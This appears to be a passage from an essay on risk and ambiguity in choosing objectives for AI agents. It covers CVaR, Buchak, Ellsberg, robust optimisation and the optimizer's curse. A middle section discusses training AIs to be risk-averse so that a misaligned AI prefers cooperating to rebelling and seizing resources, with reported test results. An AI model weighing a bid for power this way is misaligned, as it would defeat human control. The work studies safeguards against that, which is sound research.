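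Critics object that Buchak's theory leads people to choose one series of acts when another would have been better whatever happened. Suppose someone with r(p) = p² holds the sure million, and an exploiter adds $2,000 to the $1 million outcome of "mixed". She still prefers the sure million. The exploiter then tells her whether the 89% event has happened. If it has, "mixed" pays $1,002,000, which beats her $1,000,000. If it hasn't, "mixed" offers ten chances in eleven of $5 million, which scores (10/11)² × 2 = 1.65, against 1 for the sure million. Either way she will pay $1,000 to switch, and she ends up with "mixed" minus the fee, when she could have had "mixed" for nothing.

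According to Briggs, Buchak replies that only a naive chooser falls for this, because she takes whatever step looks best at the time and ignores what she will do next. A sophisticated chooser foresees the switch, but she will then pay a small fee *not* to be told about the event, so that she can keep the sure million. Keeping the million without paying would be better, but Buchak argues that she can't do this, because she knows she would switch once she heard the news. A resolute chooser, who settles on a plan and sticks to it, avoids both problems.

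Briggs counts it against the theory that it may permit too much, since sophisticated choosers, who plan around their own predicted choices, can still end up with a dominated set of acts. Engineers could avoid this by resolutely following a plan made in advance, but it would still be odd for a safety team to pay to stay ignorant. A team with this attitude to risk might turn down a free test that would separate the harmless tasks from the dangerous ones.

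Richard Pettigrew argues in *Risk, Rationality and Expected Utility Theory* (2015) that expected-utility theory can accommodate every preference that Buchak's theory can, if the description of an outcome includes features of the gamble that produced it. Getting nothing after turning down a sure million is then a worse outcome than getting nothing from a long shot, and the Allais preferences maximise expected utility. Buchak devotes a chapter to rejecting this kind of redescription.

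Under redescription, the cost of a destructive action would depend on how often the model makes other errors, so nobody could enter it in a cost table before training. If costs can vary in this way, minimising the average may be equivalent to minimising a tail objective, and someone still has to choose the attitude to risk.

Johanna Thoma and Jonathan Weisberg challenge the Allais evidence. Money isn't valuable for its own sake, they point out, so receiving $1 million is itself a gamble over the ways a life might go. They model the outcomes $0, $1 million and $5 million as bell curves centred on utilities of 0, 1 and 2, and try risk functions of the form r(p) = pˣ. If each amount had one fixed utility, any exponent x from about 1.8 to 7.3 would give the Allais preferences. According to Buchak, the range narrows to between 2.05 and 2.9 when the curves have a spread of 0.1, and no exponent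 works when the spread is 0.2 or more. A spread as small as 0.1 is hard to believe, because it implies a probability of 0.9999999999999 that life would go better with the million.

Buchak replies that the curves should be skewed, because a million makes the worst lives much less likely without ruling them out, while having nothing leaves a small chance of a very good life. With strong skew, and with $5 million only 1.3 times as good as $1 million, r(p) = p² gives the Allais preferences for spreads up to 0.17, though she admits that these numbers are speculative. She also replies that people in a thought experiment take the prizes at face value, so they answer the simple version, and that the same pattern turns up with health and grades.

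I think the second reply is enough to save Allais as an example. More important for machine learning, both sides agree that r applies to final outcomes, and that applying it separately to gambles nested inside a larger one gives the wrong answer. Each task an AI agent performs is a gamble nested inside a deployment. Buchak's theory therefore does not recommend CVaR over individual tasks to an organisation that cares about its total losses.

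### On whose behalf the agent takes risks

An AI agent usually acts for people who have their own attitudes to risk, and "risk-averse" can describe different attitudes. *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems* (2024), a report from the research organisation Rethink Priorities, distinguishes people who dislike unknown probabilities, people who think very improbable outcomes should be ignored, and people who care more about avoiding the worst outcomes than about gaining the best. Only the last attitude resembles a tail objective. Someone who ignored very improbable outcomes might leave the destructive actions out of the comparison and choose Model A because it wastes fewer tasks.

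Thoma, in *Risk Imposition by Artificial Agents* (2022), asks whose attitude to risk should count, and calls this the moral proxy problem. She assumes that artificial agents aren't morally responsible themselves and act as proxies for humans. Those humans might be individual users, or the designers, distributors and regulators who can control many agents at once. A user sees one risky decision and may reasonably be cautious about it, while a designer sees the combined effect of a great many. If those decisions are independent, the gamble with the better average is almost sure to come out ahead over all of them.

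Comparing the two AI agents shows how much this matters. The table gives the CVaR of the *total* cost at α = 0.01. The figures for 1,000 tasks and for a million independent tasks are approximate.

| Whose total | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| One task | 10.99 | 2.0 |
| A user's 1,000 tasks, errors independent | 1,500 | 1,150 |
| A company's million tasks, errors independent | 148,000 | 169,000 |
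| A company's million tasks, errors from one shared flaw | 10,020,000 | 1,150,000 |

The user should take B and the company should take A, even though both judge by the worst 1% of outcomes. The ranking flips somewhere between 200,000 and 250,000 tasks, because the gap between the expected totals grows in proportion to the number of tasks, while the spread grows only with the square root of that number.

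Repeating a gamble many times doesn't remove every kind of risk aversion. Paul Samuelson once offered a colleague an even chance of winning $200 or losing $100. The colleague refused, but said he would accept a hundred such bets. Samuelson argued in 1963 that an expected-utility maximiser can't consistently accept the hundred bets if he would refuse the single bet at every level of wealth he might reach. After 99 bets he would refuse the hundredth, so 100 bets are worse for him than 99, and by the same reasoning 99 are worse than 98, and so on down to none. If a company's costs already include that much caution, a larger volume doesn't make the risk more acceptable. The flip in the table depends on applying CVaR to a total whose costs add up.

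Independence is the less plausible assumption. Copies of one model share their weights, so an unusual input that causes an error in one will tend to do so in the rest. In the last row of the table, a shared flaw surfaces in 1% of periods of a million tasks. In each of those periods, it causes 10,000 destructive actions under Model A and 1,000 under Model B. Each model's long-run error rates are unchanged, so the expected totals are still 120,000 and 160,000. But the company's worst 1% of periods are now almost nine times as bad under A as under B.

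A designer who considers totals over many tasks can therefore still have reason to be cautious if errors cluster. CVaR over single tasks doesn't measure this risk, since it is 10.99 and 2.0 whether the errors are scattered or clustered. To measure it, the company would have to estimate how its totals vary from one period to the next. An expected-utility theorist would, as before, assign a cost to the whole period instead.

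### Training an agent to be risk-averse

So far the risk aversion has belonged to the people who choose the objective. Engineers can also try to train the AI itself to be cautious about gambles, and this needs no tail objective at all. Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026), from a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, proposes training AIs so that each additional unit of resources, such as money or computing power, is worth less to them than the last. The aim is protection against a misaligned AI, one whose goals differ from those its developers intended. The recommended utility function is

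u(w) = 1 − e^(−kw),

where w is the AI's wealth in dollars and k sets the degree of risk aversion. Economists call this constant absolute risk aversion, because the AI's choices between gambles don't depend on how much it already has.

Suppose a misaligned AI values x dollars at 1 − e^(−kx), with k = 0.01. It thinks it has a 50% chance of seizing everything if it rebels and a 51% chance that humans will pay it x dollars if it cooperates. Since utility can never exceed 1, rebellion is worth at most 0.5. Cooperation is worth 0.51 × (1 − e^(−0.01x)), which passes 0.5 when x is about $394. Spread over time, that is around 10 cents a day. A risk-neutral AI would want more than half the universe in return for cooperating. If k is too high, however, the AI will choose a near-certain theft of $10 over a 51% chance of earning $394.

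Forethought stresses that this function satisfies all four von Neumann-Morgenstern axioms, which Buchak's theory does not, so the AI is safe from the usual money pumps. Samuelson's argument also implies that if the AI refuses a gamble once, it will refuse any number of independent repetitions, and its copies have no reason to move towards risk neutrality together.

The proposal doesn't depend on whether such preferences are wise. Forethought says that preferring a 51% chance of $394 to a 50% chance of the universe seems unwise, but recommends giving AIs such preferences because they would make cooperation cheap to buy. An AI that is cautious with its own resources also need not be cautious with the user's. Hedge funds pay risk-averse traders in ways that lead them to make nearly risk-neutral bets with the fund's money, and Forethought thinks developers could do the same with AIs.

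Engineers can try to instil these preferences with ordinary training methods. They compute the option with the highest expected u in each of many gambles and train on those answers with an average loss. Forethought warns that such methods may not be enough on their own. Forethought also describes a scheme for reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from numerical rewards. After each step the trainers pay the AI just enough to raise u by a fixed multiple β of its discounted reward for that step. Over a whole episode the increases add up to

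u(final wealth) = β × (total discounted reward) + u(initial wealth).

A policy that maximises the average reward then also maximises expected u. The scheme does not train any particular attitude to risk if a task can only pass or fail, because the policy most likely to pass is best under every attitude to risk.

### Whether the caution carries over to high stakes

Developers can afford to train models on gambles worth a few dollars, but they worry about a model making a bid for power. Zhang, Okoroafor and colleagues (2026), in *Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Risk Aversion in Language Models*, tested how far the training carries over, mainly on Qwen3-8B, a small open model. They trained it on written gambles with prizes up to $100, using k = 0.01 to determine the right answer. They then gave it choices at astronomical stakes between a "Cooperate" option, with a good chance of a modest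 payment, and a "Rebel" option, with a lower chance of an enormous one.

| Training on low-stakes gambles | Chose "Cooperate" at astronomical stakes |
|---|---|
| None | 2% |
| Fine-tuning on 1,000 worked answers | about 70% |
| The same, with 300 of the questions replaced by exact ties | about 70% |
| Preference training on 600 pairs of better and worse answers | 52% |
| Steering the model's internal activations | 39% |

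The effect persisted across a jump of 98 orders of magnitude, and Zhang and colleagues found similar effects in four other models, but they conclude that it is too inconsistent to serve as a failsafe. If a model cooperated in 70% of cases and its choices were independent, it would have less than a 3% chance of cooperating in ten cases in a row. The stakes were also imaginary, and an AI that answers a quiz cautiously may behave differently when it has a real opportunity to seize something.

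A follow-up suggests that the model partly learned the format of the quiz. In *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents*, Dhoot, Pandey and colleagues (2026) reran the fine-tuning and preference-training methods on four newer models of 9 to 31 billion parameters. They compared these with a method that never used the quiz format, in which they wrote a first-person description of a risk-averse character and trained each model to behave as though it had been given that description. They then changed the form of the test, for example by hiding the decision inside a longer task or replacing numerical probabilities with words like "likely".

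On the two Qwen models, the best character-trained version made the right choice in 90% and 95% of these altered cases, against 46% to 57% for the older recipes. This comparison favors character training because it sets the best of twelve versions against single versions of the older recipes. On the two Gemma models, the older recipes did as well or better. Without the menu of options, models trained on the quiz often staked the whole budget on the gamble. After character training, the largest Gemma model was too cautious on every item that tested for the right degree of caution, and all four models were more inclined to prefer immediate rewards.

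Qwen3-8B may also be unusual in having almost no risk attitude before risk-aversion training. *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors* (2026) measured the risk premium, the share of a gamble's expected value that a model will give up for certainty, at stakes from $10 to $10 million. Qwen3-8B stayed close to neutral throughout. Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash gave up about 5% at the lowest stakes and roughly 15% at the highest, and GPT 5.6 Sol went from neutral to about 8%. The paper suggests that these larger models may be reproducing a human pattern from their training data. Risk-aversion training on such a model would modify an attitude that already changes with the size of the bet, so a test with small sums would be weak evidence of how the model handles large ones.

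## Tail objectives as a hedge against wrong probabilities

An engineer can accept the expected-utility case and still doubt the error rates in her log. A tail objective such as CVaR lets her act on that doubt, because it equals an expected cost computed with the same error costs but less favourable probabilities.

### Reweighting the log

Average-loss training gives each of the n examples in a log a weight of 1/n. Imagine an adversary who wants the model to look as costly as possible and may change the weights under two rules. The weights must still add up to 1, and no weight may grow by more than a factor 1/α, so none may exceed 1/(αn). If Lᵢ is the cost of example i and qᵢ its new weight, the adversary's problem is to

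maximise q₁L₁ + … + qₙLₙ, subject to 0 ≤ qᵢ ≤ 1/(αn) and q₁ + … + qₙ = 1.

If an example has some weight while a costlier one is still below its cap, moving weight to the costlier one raises the total. The adversary therefore keeps moving weight until the costliest examples are all at the cap. Each of them holds 1/(αn), so the weight runs out after αn examples. The result is the plain average of the worst αn costs, which is CVaR.

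If αn isn't a whole number, the last example gets the leftover fraction. Curi and colleagues simplify by rounding αn down and setting the cap to match, which makes the adversary a little stronger. With 150 examples and α = 0.01, their version lets the adversary put all the weight on the worst example, while the exact cap would limit that example to two thirds.

The running example has a million tasks and an α of 0.01, so no task can receive more than 1/10,000 of the weight. Model A's 100 destructive actions therefore receive 1% of the weight, and wasted tasks receive the other 99%.

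| | A, in the log | A, worst case | B, in the log | B, worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Done properly (cost 0) | 97.99% | 0% | 84.999% | 0% |
| Wasted (cost 1) | 2% | 99% | 15% | 99.9% |
| Destructive (cost 1,000) | 0.01% | 1% | 0.001% | 0.1% |
| Expected cost | 0.12 | 10.99 | 0.16 | 1.999 |

The worst-case costs are the CVaRs from before. The costs in the left-hand column are the same throughout, and only the percentages have moved.

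A short inequality confirms that the adversary can't do better. For any threshold t, a cost Lᵢ is at most t + max(0, Lᵢ − t). Averaging with the adversary's weights, and using the cap on each, gives

q₁L₁ + … + qₙLₙ ≤ t + (1/(αn)) · [max(0, L₁ − t) + … + max(0, Lₙ − t)].

Each value of t therefore gives an upper bound on the adversary's total. For Model A, the bound is 12 at t = 0 and 1 + 100 × 0.0001 × 999 = 10.99 at t = 1, and the adversary reaches the second bound. The right-hand side is Rockafellar and Uryasev's formula, which engineers can minimise over t and the model's parameters together.

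### What the reweighting guarantees

If deployment raises no outcome's probability by more than a factor of 1/α, the adversary could have chosen the deployment distribution, so the expected cost in deployment is at most the CVaR in training. At α = 0.01, Model A will cost at most 10.99 per task on average, and Model B at most 2.0, even if some of their errors become a hundred times as common. Real changes in conditions may exceed that limit. In particular, the bound does not cover outcomes that never occur in training, because multiplying a probability of zero by any factor leaves it at zero.

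The guarantee is a ceiling on the cost, not a forecast of it. If both kinds of error became three times as common, A would still cost less than B (0.36 versus 0.48 per task), and both would be far below their ceilings.

It also applies to the CVaR of the true training distribution, which can only be estimated from a log. In work on privacy, Mansouri proves that changing one record can move a log's CVaR by as much as the highest possible cost divided by αn. For the million tasks, this is 1,000/10,000 = 0.1, compared with 0.001 for the average. An engineer who adopts CVaR because she distrusts the frequencies of rare events makes her objective up to 100 times as sensitive to the few records used to estimate those frequencies.

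The two worst cases in the table are different distributions because the adversary chooses the worst weights for each model after seeing it. CVaR therefore doesn't compare A and B under a single pessimistic distribution. Curi and colleagues treat training as a game in which one player adjusts the model and the other adjusts the weights. If the game has an equilibrium, where neither player would change their choice alone, the model has the lowest expected cost under the equilibrium weights. The engineer then makes the same choice as an expected-cost minimiser who believed that distribution, although she needn't think it likely. Such equilibria don't always exist. Bäuerle and Glauner (2020), in *Distributionally Robust Markov Decision Processes and Their Connection to Risk Measures*, construct a sequential problem in which it matters whether the decision maker or the adversary moves first.

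### Ellsberg's urns

The usual defence of planning for a bad distribution instead of the most likely one starts with an experiment about urns. The economist Daniel Ellsberg devised it to challenge Leonard Savage's version of expected-utility theory, in which a person's choices reveal her own probabilities for events. *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms* (Ellsberg, 1961) describes situations in which many reasonable people don't conform to Savage's axioms and don't wish to.

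One urn holds 50 black balls and 50 red ones. Another holds 100 balls, each black or red, in an unknown proportion. Someone draws a ball from each, and a correct bet on its colour pays $100. *Maxmin Expected Utility with a Non-Unique Prior* (Gilboa and Schmeidler, 1986) reports that people typically don't care which colour they bet on, but prefer betting on the known urn.

No probability fits these preferences. Let p be a person's probability that the ball from the unknown urn is black. If she prefers to bet on black from the known urn, p must be below one half. If she also prefers to bet on red from the known urn, 1 − p must be below one half too, which is impossible because p and 1 − p sum to one.

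Each bet pays either $100 or nothing, so every utility function that favours more money ranks the bets by the probability of winning. No change to the utility of $100 or the cost of losing can therefore reproduce the preference. It is what economists call ambiguity aversion, which is distinct from risk aversion.

Ellsberg's better-known version uses one urn with 90 balls, of which 30 are red and the other 60 are black or yellow in an unknown proportion. Most people would rather bet on red than on black. If yellow also wins in both bets, most people switch and prefer "black or yellow", which is known to have 60 winning balls, to "red or yellow". Savage's sure-thing principle, the counterpart of the independence axiom when the probabilities aren't given, implies that adding yellow to both bets shouldn't change the choice.

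Ellsberg put such bets to leading theorists. Paul Samuelson's answers respected the axioms, but Savage's own answers did not, and Savage stood by them when Ellsberg tested him. A minority of people preferred the more ambiguous bets, and Ellsberg thought them no less reasonable, so even on his view, being reasonable doesn't require aversion to ambiguity.

### Maxmin expected utility

Gilboa and Schmeidler turned the urn pattern into a general theory. They suggest that someone facing the unknown urn has too little information to settle on one probability, so she considers a set C of distributions possible and judges each option by its lowest expected utility over C. In terms of error costs, she picks the option that minimises

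max over P in C of E_P[cost].

If she thinks the unknown urn holds between 40 and 60 black balls, her lowest chance of winning there is 0.4 for either colour. The known urn gives 0.5, so she bets on it.

Their theorem, which they published in its final form in 1989, derives this rule from axioms about preferences, as the von Neumann-Morgenstern theorem does for expected utility. An option in their theory assigns to each state of the world a lottery with known probabilities. They keep completeness, transitivity and continuity, and require that an option which is at least as good in every state is at least as good overall. They change the independence axiom in two ways:

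- Certainty-independence: a preference between two options must survive mixing only when the third option is constant, meaning that it offers the same lottery in every state. The ordinary axiom allows any third option.
- Uncertainty aversion: if two options are equally good, a mixture of them is at least as good as either.

Suppose a person finds the two bets on the unknown urn equally good and lets a fair coin decide which colour to back. Her chance of winning is ½p + ½(1 − p) = ½ whatever the urn contains, so the coin has removed the ambiguity. Ordinary independence would make this mixture exactly as good as each of the two bets, and Gilboa and Schmeidler mention the objection that the axiom ignores the value of hedging. They weaken it to apply only to mixtures with a constant option, because a constant option can't hedge anything and such mixtures are also easier to picture.

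A person who follows the maxmin rule maximises expected utility when the probabilities are known. Her choices between gambles with known probabilities satisfy the independence axiom, so she never shows the Allais pattern and can't be money-pumped with them. Buchak's theory, by contrast, permits the Allais pattern. An engineer who defends CVaR as a hedge against wrong probabilities can agree that risk aversion beyond the error costs counts the same caution twice.

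The theory also explains how harmless tasks could reverse a CVaR ranking. In that example, option X cost 4 for certain, option Y cost 9 with probability 0.3, and α was 0.5. On the task alone, the adversary can double Y's failure rate to 0.6, so the worst-case expected costs are 4 for X and 5.4 for Y. Now suppose a coin known to be fair decides whether a harmless task replaces this one. A harmless task costs 0 in every state, so it is a constant option. The ranking therefore stays the same, as certainty-independence requires, because both worst-case costs halve, to 2 and 2.7.

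CVaR over the pooled log gave 4 and 2.7 instead. There, the adversary may also change the proportion of harmless tasks. It doubles the share of real tasks from a half to the whole, which uses up the permitted factor, so it can't also raise Y's failure rate. The reversal happened because the adversary could distort a proportion that the manager knew. Someone who uses CVaR as a hedge should let the adversary change only the probabilities she doubts.

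Gilboa and Schmeidler interpret the set C in two ways. It can be a person's own set of beliefs, which expected-utility theory would limit to a single probability distribution. It can also be the set of distributions that are possible in a statistical problem. Under the second interpretation, the theorem supports the statistician Abraham Wald's recommendation to minimise the worst case when a prior distribution "does not exist or is unknown to the experimenter".

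The theorem doesn't determine how large C should be. Any closed and convex set of distributions satisfies its conditions, including CVaR's set of reweightings. Uncertainty aversion is also an assumption, which someone may reject. Bäuerle and Glauner describe the usual alternative, in which the decision maker puts a probability distribution on the unknown quantities and updates it as data arrive. Whether anything is then left to hedge depends on how the uncertain error rates enter the expected cost.

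When decisions are made in stages, the plan that looks best under the worst case today may no longer look best tomorrow, when some of the uncertainty has gone. Bäuerle and Glauner explain that decision makers avoid these reversals if the set of distributions satisfies a condition called rectangularity. In effect, the adversary must be free to choose each step's distribution separately. This rules out many natural sets, such as one that limits the total distortion over all steps, and it can make the worst case much worse.

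### Distributionally robust optimisation

Distributionally robust optimisation (DRO) turns the maxmin rule into a computational method by finding the decision with the lowest worst-case expected cost over an uncertainty set, often called an ambiguity set. In *Distributionally Robust Optimization*, Kuhn, Shafiee and Wiesemann (2024) trace the method to Herbert Scarf's 1958 study of a newsvendor ordering stock while knowing only the mean and variance of demand. Rahimian and Mehrotra (2019), in a review also titled *Distributionally Robust Optimization*, place it between stochastic optimisation, which relies on one distribution, and robust optimisation, which ignores probabilities and optimises for the worst possible outcome. CVaR covers the same range as α changes. At α = 1 the uncertainty set contains only the distribution in the log, and at α = 1/n the worst-case distribution can put all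 its weight on the single worst example.

Early work used sets of all distributions with given means and variances. Kuhn and colleagues object that such sets include implausible distributions that ample data would rule out. Later researchers therefore used neighbourhoods around the logged distribution, with an adjustable radius. If the radius shrinks to zero as data accumulate, and the log comes to match the true distribution, the method reduces to minimising the average. CVaR's set does not shrink when engineers hold α fixed, so the adversary may multiply probabilities by a hundred after a million tasks, just as it could after a thousand.

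### Robust control

Robust control is a branch of engineering that designs systems to keep performing well when their real parameters differ from the model's. The economists Lars Peter Hansen and Thomas Sargent adapted it to economic decisions. *Robust Control and Model Misspecification* (Hansen, Sargent and colleagues, 2004) studies a decision maker who has an approximating model and fears that a distorted version of it generates the data. The paper limits the distortion by its relative entropy, R(Q‖P) = Σ q · ln(q/p), which is small when data would rarely distinguish the distorted distribution Q from the model P. The resulting games against an adversary are related to Gilboa and Schmeidler's theory. *Risk, ambiguity, and misspecification* (Hansen and Sargent, 2024) uses ideas from robust control within statistical decision theory to study how deep uncertainty should influence prudent decisions.

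A common variant charges the adversary a price θ for each unit of relative entropy instead of setting a limit. The worst case then has a simple form:

max over Q of { E_Q[cost] − θ · R(Q‖P) } = θ · ln E_P[exp(cost/θ)].

With θ = 200, the value is about 2.95 for Model A and 0.44 for Model B. This adversary makes A's destructive actions about 146 times as common but leaves its wasted tasks almost unchanged, because distorting a probability is worth the penalty only where the error cost is high. The CVaR adversary faces no such penalty, and it put 99% of the weight on wasted tasks once the destructive actions had reached their cap.

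The right-hand side is also the certain loss that a person with constant absolute risk aversion k = 1/θ would find as bad as the uncertain one. Forethought recommends training AIs to have this kind of risk aversion. An engineer who distrusts her probabilities and penalizes relative entropy therefore ranks models exactly as she would if she trusted them and had this utility function. A later printing of *Robust Control and Model Misspecification* (Hansen and Sargent, 2014) also connects its robust decision rules with an older risk-sensitive criterion.

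### Which other risk measures have a dual form

The link between tail objectives and worst cases extends to what finance researchers call coherent risk measures. Applied to costs, such a measure must not fall when costs rise in every case, must rise by c when every cost rises by c, and must double when all costs double. Its value for two combined positions must also not exceed the sum of their separate values. Kuhn and colleagues credit Artzner, Delbaen and others with showing that, given a technical continuity condition, each coherent measure equals the highest expected cost over some set of distributions.

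The table gives the uncertainty sets for five measures and the values for the two AI agents at α = 0.01.

| Measure | What the adversary may do | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected cost | Nothing | 0.12 | 0.16 |
| Equal blend of average and CVaR | Multiply each probability by between 0.5 and 50.5 | 5.56 | 1.08 |
| CVaR | Multiply each probability by between 0 and 100 | 10.99 | 2.0 |
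| Entropic value at risk | Choose any distribution with relative entropy up to ln(1/α) | about 574 | about 460 |
| Highest possible cost | Choose any distribution over the logged outcomes | 1,000 | 1,000 |

The blend has a lower limit on each weight because half of the objective is still the average.

Entropic value at risk, which Amir Ahmadi-Javid introduced in 2012, replaces the cap on each probability with a limit on relative entropy. Every distribution that satisfies the cap of 1/α also satisfies this limit, so the measure is never lower than CVaR and can be far higher. At α = 0.01, the adversary can make about 57% of Model A's tasks destructive, more than 5,000 times the original share. The same α therefore gives very different amounts of caution under different uncertainty sets.

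Value at risk is missing from the table because it fails the condition on combined positions. The penalised measure from robust control fails the condition on doubling. It still corresponds to a worst case over probability distributions, but it applies a penalty for distorting the probabilities instead of limiting them to a fixed set.

### Two ways to set the tail fraction

Researchers often switch between the two justifications without saying so. Curi and colleagues call their learner risk-averse, then a page later say that the same objective guards against a shift in the data. Bäuerle and Glauner call a decision maker "very risk averse" if she plans for the worst distribution because she can't estimate the true one properly, though in Gilboa and Schmeidler's terms she is averse to ambiguity. The mathematics is the same under both justifications, but α is chosen differently.

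Under the risk-aversion reading, the probabilities are known and α expresses the engineer's attitude to risk. She can find her α by asking what known chance of a destructive action she would accept to avoid wasting one task for certain. For a small chance r, the gamble has a CVaR of 1,000r/α and the wasted task has a CVaR of 1, so she is indifferent when r = α/1,000. If she would accept at most a 1-in-5,000 chance, her α is 0.2. An expected-utility theorist would reply that she should have set the cost of a destructive action at 5,000. More data or a better log would give her no reason to change α.

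When a tail objective is used as a hedge, 1/α is the largest factor by which an outcome's probability in deployment could exceed its probability in training, so evidence can support or refute a choice of α. Suppose that records from earlier releases suggest no outcome will become more than four times as common. Then α should be 0.25, and the worst-case costs are 0.48 for Model A and 0.64 for Model B, so the hedge favours Model A, as the average does. The value α = 0.01 is familiar from finance, but an engineer who copies it as a hedge is planning for outcomes to become up to a hundred times as common.

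One way to tell whether someone is hedging or risk-averse is to ask what she would do if auditors established the error rates exactly. If she was hedging, she would go back to minimising the average, because her uncertainty set would shrink to a single distribution, whereas if she was risk-averse she would keep the same α.

The two readings also differ on repeated tasks. Independent good and bad luck largely cancels out over a million tasks, but errors in the probabilities do not, because a wrong rate applies to every task. If Model A's true distribution is the worst one the cap allows, a million tasks will cost about 10,990,000, or 10.99 each. The hedge can therefore use single tasks and still account for what matters to the company, as long as the same mistaken distribution applies to all of them.

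Evidence may also support different limits on how much more common each error could become, though someone who chooses α by taste would have no use for it. The engineer might think that destructive actions could become 50 times as common after release, but that wasted tasks could at most double. The worst-case costs would then be 5.04 for Model A and 0.80 for Model B. No single value of α expresses those limits, so she would need a different uncertainty set.

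A person can be cautious both about known risks and about probabilities that may be wrong. *Allais, Ellsberg, and Preferences for Hedging* (Dean and Ortoleva, 2012) proposes a single axiom, a generalised preference for hedging, that covers both ambiguity aversion and the attraction to certainty in gambles with known odds. With CVaR, the factors from the two kinds of caution multiply. Suppose the engineer would choose α = 0.2 if she trusted the probabilities, but fears that any of them could be four times too low. The adversary first multiplies probabilities by up to 4, and her own risk aversion then multiplies them by up to 5, so the combined factor is up to 20 and the effective α is 0.05.

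At α = 0.05 she chooses Model B, which has a CVaR of 1.2 against 2.4 for Model A. If an audit then confirms the logged rates, her own taste is the only remaining reason for risk aversion, so her α returns to 0.2. The CVaRs become 0.8 for B and 0.6 for A, and she should switch to A.

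## When error rates are misestimated

An engineer who distrusts the error rates in her log can plan for worse rates by using a tail objective, or she can try to estimate the rates better. Expected-utility theorists recommend the second. The disagreement is clearest when the mix of tasks is the same in deployment as in the log, so the rates can be wrong only because the log is finite or she has misread it.

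### Why only the mean rate matters

A model that wastes a share w of its tasks and acts destructively at rate p has an expected cost of w + 1,000p per task. If the engineer doesn't know p, she can average over the values she considers possible:

E[w + 1,000p] = w + 1,000 · E[p].

The result depends on the mean of her distribution over p, not its spread. If the rate is equally likely to be 0.005% or 0.015%, the next task is as likely to go wrong as it would be at a known rate of 0.01%.

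Let the true destructive rate be k times the logged rate for both AI agents. Model A then costs 0.02 + 0.10k per task and Model B costs 0.15 + 0.01k, so B is better once k exceeds about 1.44. Suppose k is either 0.5 or 1.5, with equal odds.

| | Cost if k = 0.5 | Cost if k = 1.5 | Expected cost | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0.07 | 0.17 | 0.12 | 0.17 |
| Model B | 0.155 | 0.165 | 0.16 | 0.165 |

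Minimizing expected cost leads to A, as it would if k were known to be 1. The maxmin rule leads to B if the engineer counts both values of k as possible, because B's worst-case cost is slightly lower. Compared with A, B saves 0.005 per task if k is 1.5 but adds 0.085 per task if k is 0.5. B would have the lower expected cost only if the probability of k = 1.5 were above about 94%.

In expected-utility theory, the doubt does affect how much testing is worth doing. If an audit revealed k before release, the engineer would deploy A at k = 0.5 and B at k = 1.5, reducing the average cost from 0.12 to 0.1175. The audit is therefore worth 0.0025 per task, or 2,500 wasted tasks over a deployment of a million.

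This assumes, as before, that harm adds up across tasks. If the harm done in a month grew with the square of the number of destructive actions, the uncertainty about k would raise the expected harm by about 25%, since the average of 0.5² and 1.5² is 1.25. The spread in k would then matter, but only through its effect on expected monthly harm.

### Best guesses that are not means

The argument requires the engineer to use the mean of her uncertainty, but her estimate may not be the mean. People who estimate a rare event's probability often give a median, a value they think is as likely to be too high as too low, and they tend to be unsure of the order of magnitude. If k is equally likely to be 1/10 or 10, its mean is 5.05. The expected cost is then about 0.53 for Model A and about 0.20 for Model B, so B is much better by this measure.

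Much milder doubt is enough to change the choice. Suppose her uncertainty about k follows a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, centred on k = 1, with standard deviation σ. The mean of k is then exp(σ²/2), which passes 1.44 when σ is about 0.86. At that point she is about two-thirds sure that the true rate is within a factor of 2.4 of her guess. She should deploy B, and an expected-utility theorist would agree.

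### The optimizer's curse

A logged frequency doesn't have this problem, because on average it equals the true rate. But when engineers test many models and keep the one that looks best, that model's logged frequency is biased. Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The optimizer's curse*, named this effect and showed that the resulting disappointment may be substantial. In their simplest example, three options all have a true value of zero, and each estimate has random error with a standard deviation of 1. The highest of the three estimates averages 0.85, so the expected disappointment is 0.85.

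The optimizer's curse weakens as the options' true values get further apart. When they are one standard deviation apart, the expected disappointment is 0.54 and the chooser finds the best option 73% of the time. At three standard deviations, the figures are 0.07 and 98%. In *Correction to: "The Optimizer's Curse"*, Smith and Winkler (2007) traced the original paper's figure of 0.22, instead of 0.54, to a mistake in their simulation. The curse gets worse with more options. With 30 equally good ones, the highest estimate is about two standard deviations too high.

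Machine-learning teams can underestimate error rates whenever they compare models on a shared test set. *A Selection Premium Decomposition for the Expected Maximum of Random Walks* (2026) derives an exact formula for how much choosing the best of K models on the same data inflates measured performance, even when no model is better than the others.

Suppose engineers train 20 versions of the agent, each of which wastes 2% of its tasks and takes 17 destructive actions per 100,000 tasks. They test each version on 100,000 tasks. On average, the version with the fewest recorded destructive actions will have only about 10 by luck, which matches Model A's logged rate of 0.01%. Its apparent cost is 0.12, but its true cost is 0.19. If the engineers trained only one version of B and its estimated cost of 0.16 is sound, they will deploy the wrong model.

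The simplest remedy is to test the winner again on fresh tasks, because its luck won't carry over. Where that is too expensive, Smith and Winkler recommend a Bayesian correction, which they describe as disciplined skepticism. It moves each estimate towards the average of the group:

corrected rate = group average + s · (logged rate − group average),

where s is the variance of the real differences between the models, divided by the sum of that variance and the variance due to chance. If the 20 counts vary no more than chance would make them, s is 0 and the corrected rate is the group's 17 per 100,000. B is then the better choice. If the real differences are as large as the chance ones, s is ½ and the rate is 13.5 per 100,000. Model A then costs 0.155 and narrowly stays ahead. *The optimizer’s curse* (2026), a post on a statistics blog, recalls that a paper published a year after Smith and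 Winkler's also used a Bayesian analysis of this kind.

The correction, which pulls each model's estimated error rate toward the group average, is large for a model picked from many on the basis of a short log and small for one with a long log. It also lowers the estimated cost of models that had bad luck. Hedging with CVaR at a fixed α does not adjust for selection, log length or luck, and it never lowers an estimated cost. But the correction needs sound estimates of the group average and of how much the models really differ. If the engineers are too optimistic about either, the corrected rate will be too optimistic as well.

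### Errors that have not happened yet

Counts of zero are especially easy to misread. If a model's true destructive rate is p, the chance of seeing no destructive action in 10,000 independent tasks is (1 − p)^10,000. At p = 0.03% this is still about 5%, so by the usual 95% standard a log of 10,000 tasks with no destructive actions is compatible with any rate up to about 0.03%. A rate of 0.03% would add 0.30 to the cost per task, which an estimate using the logged rate of zero would miss.

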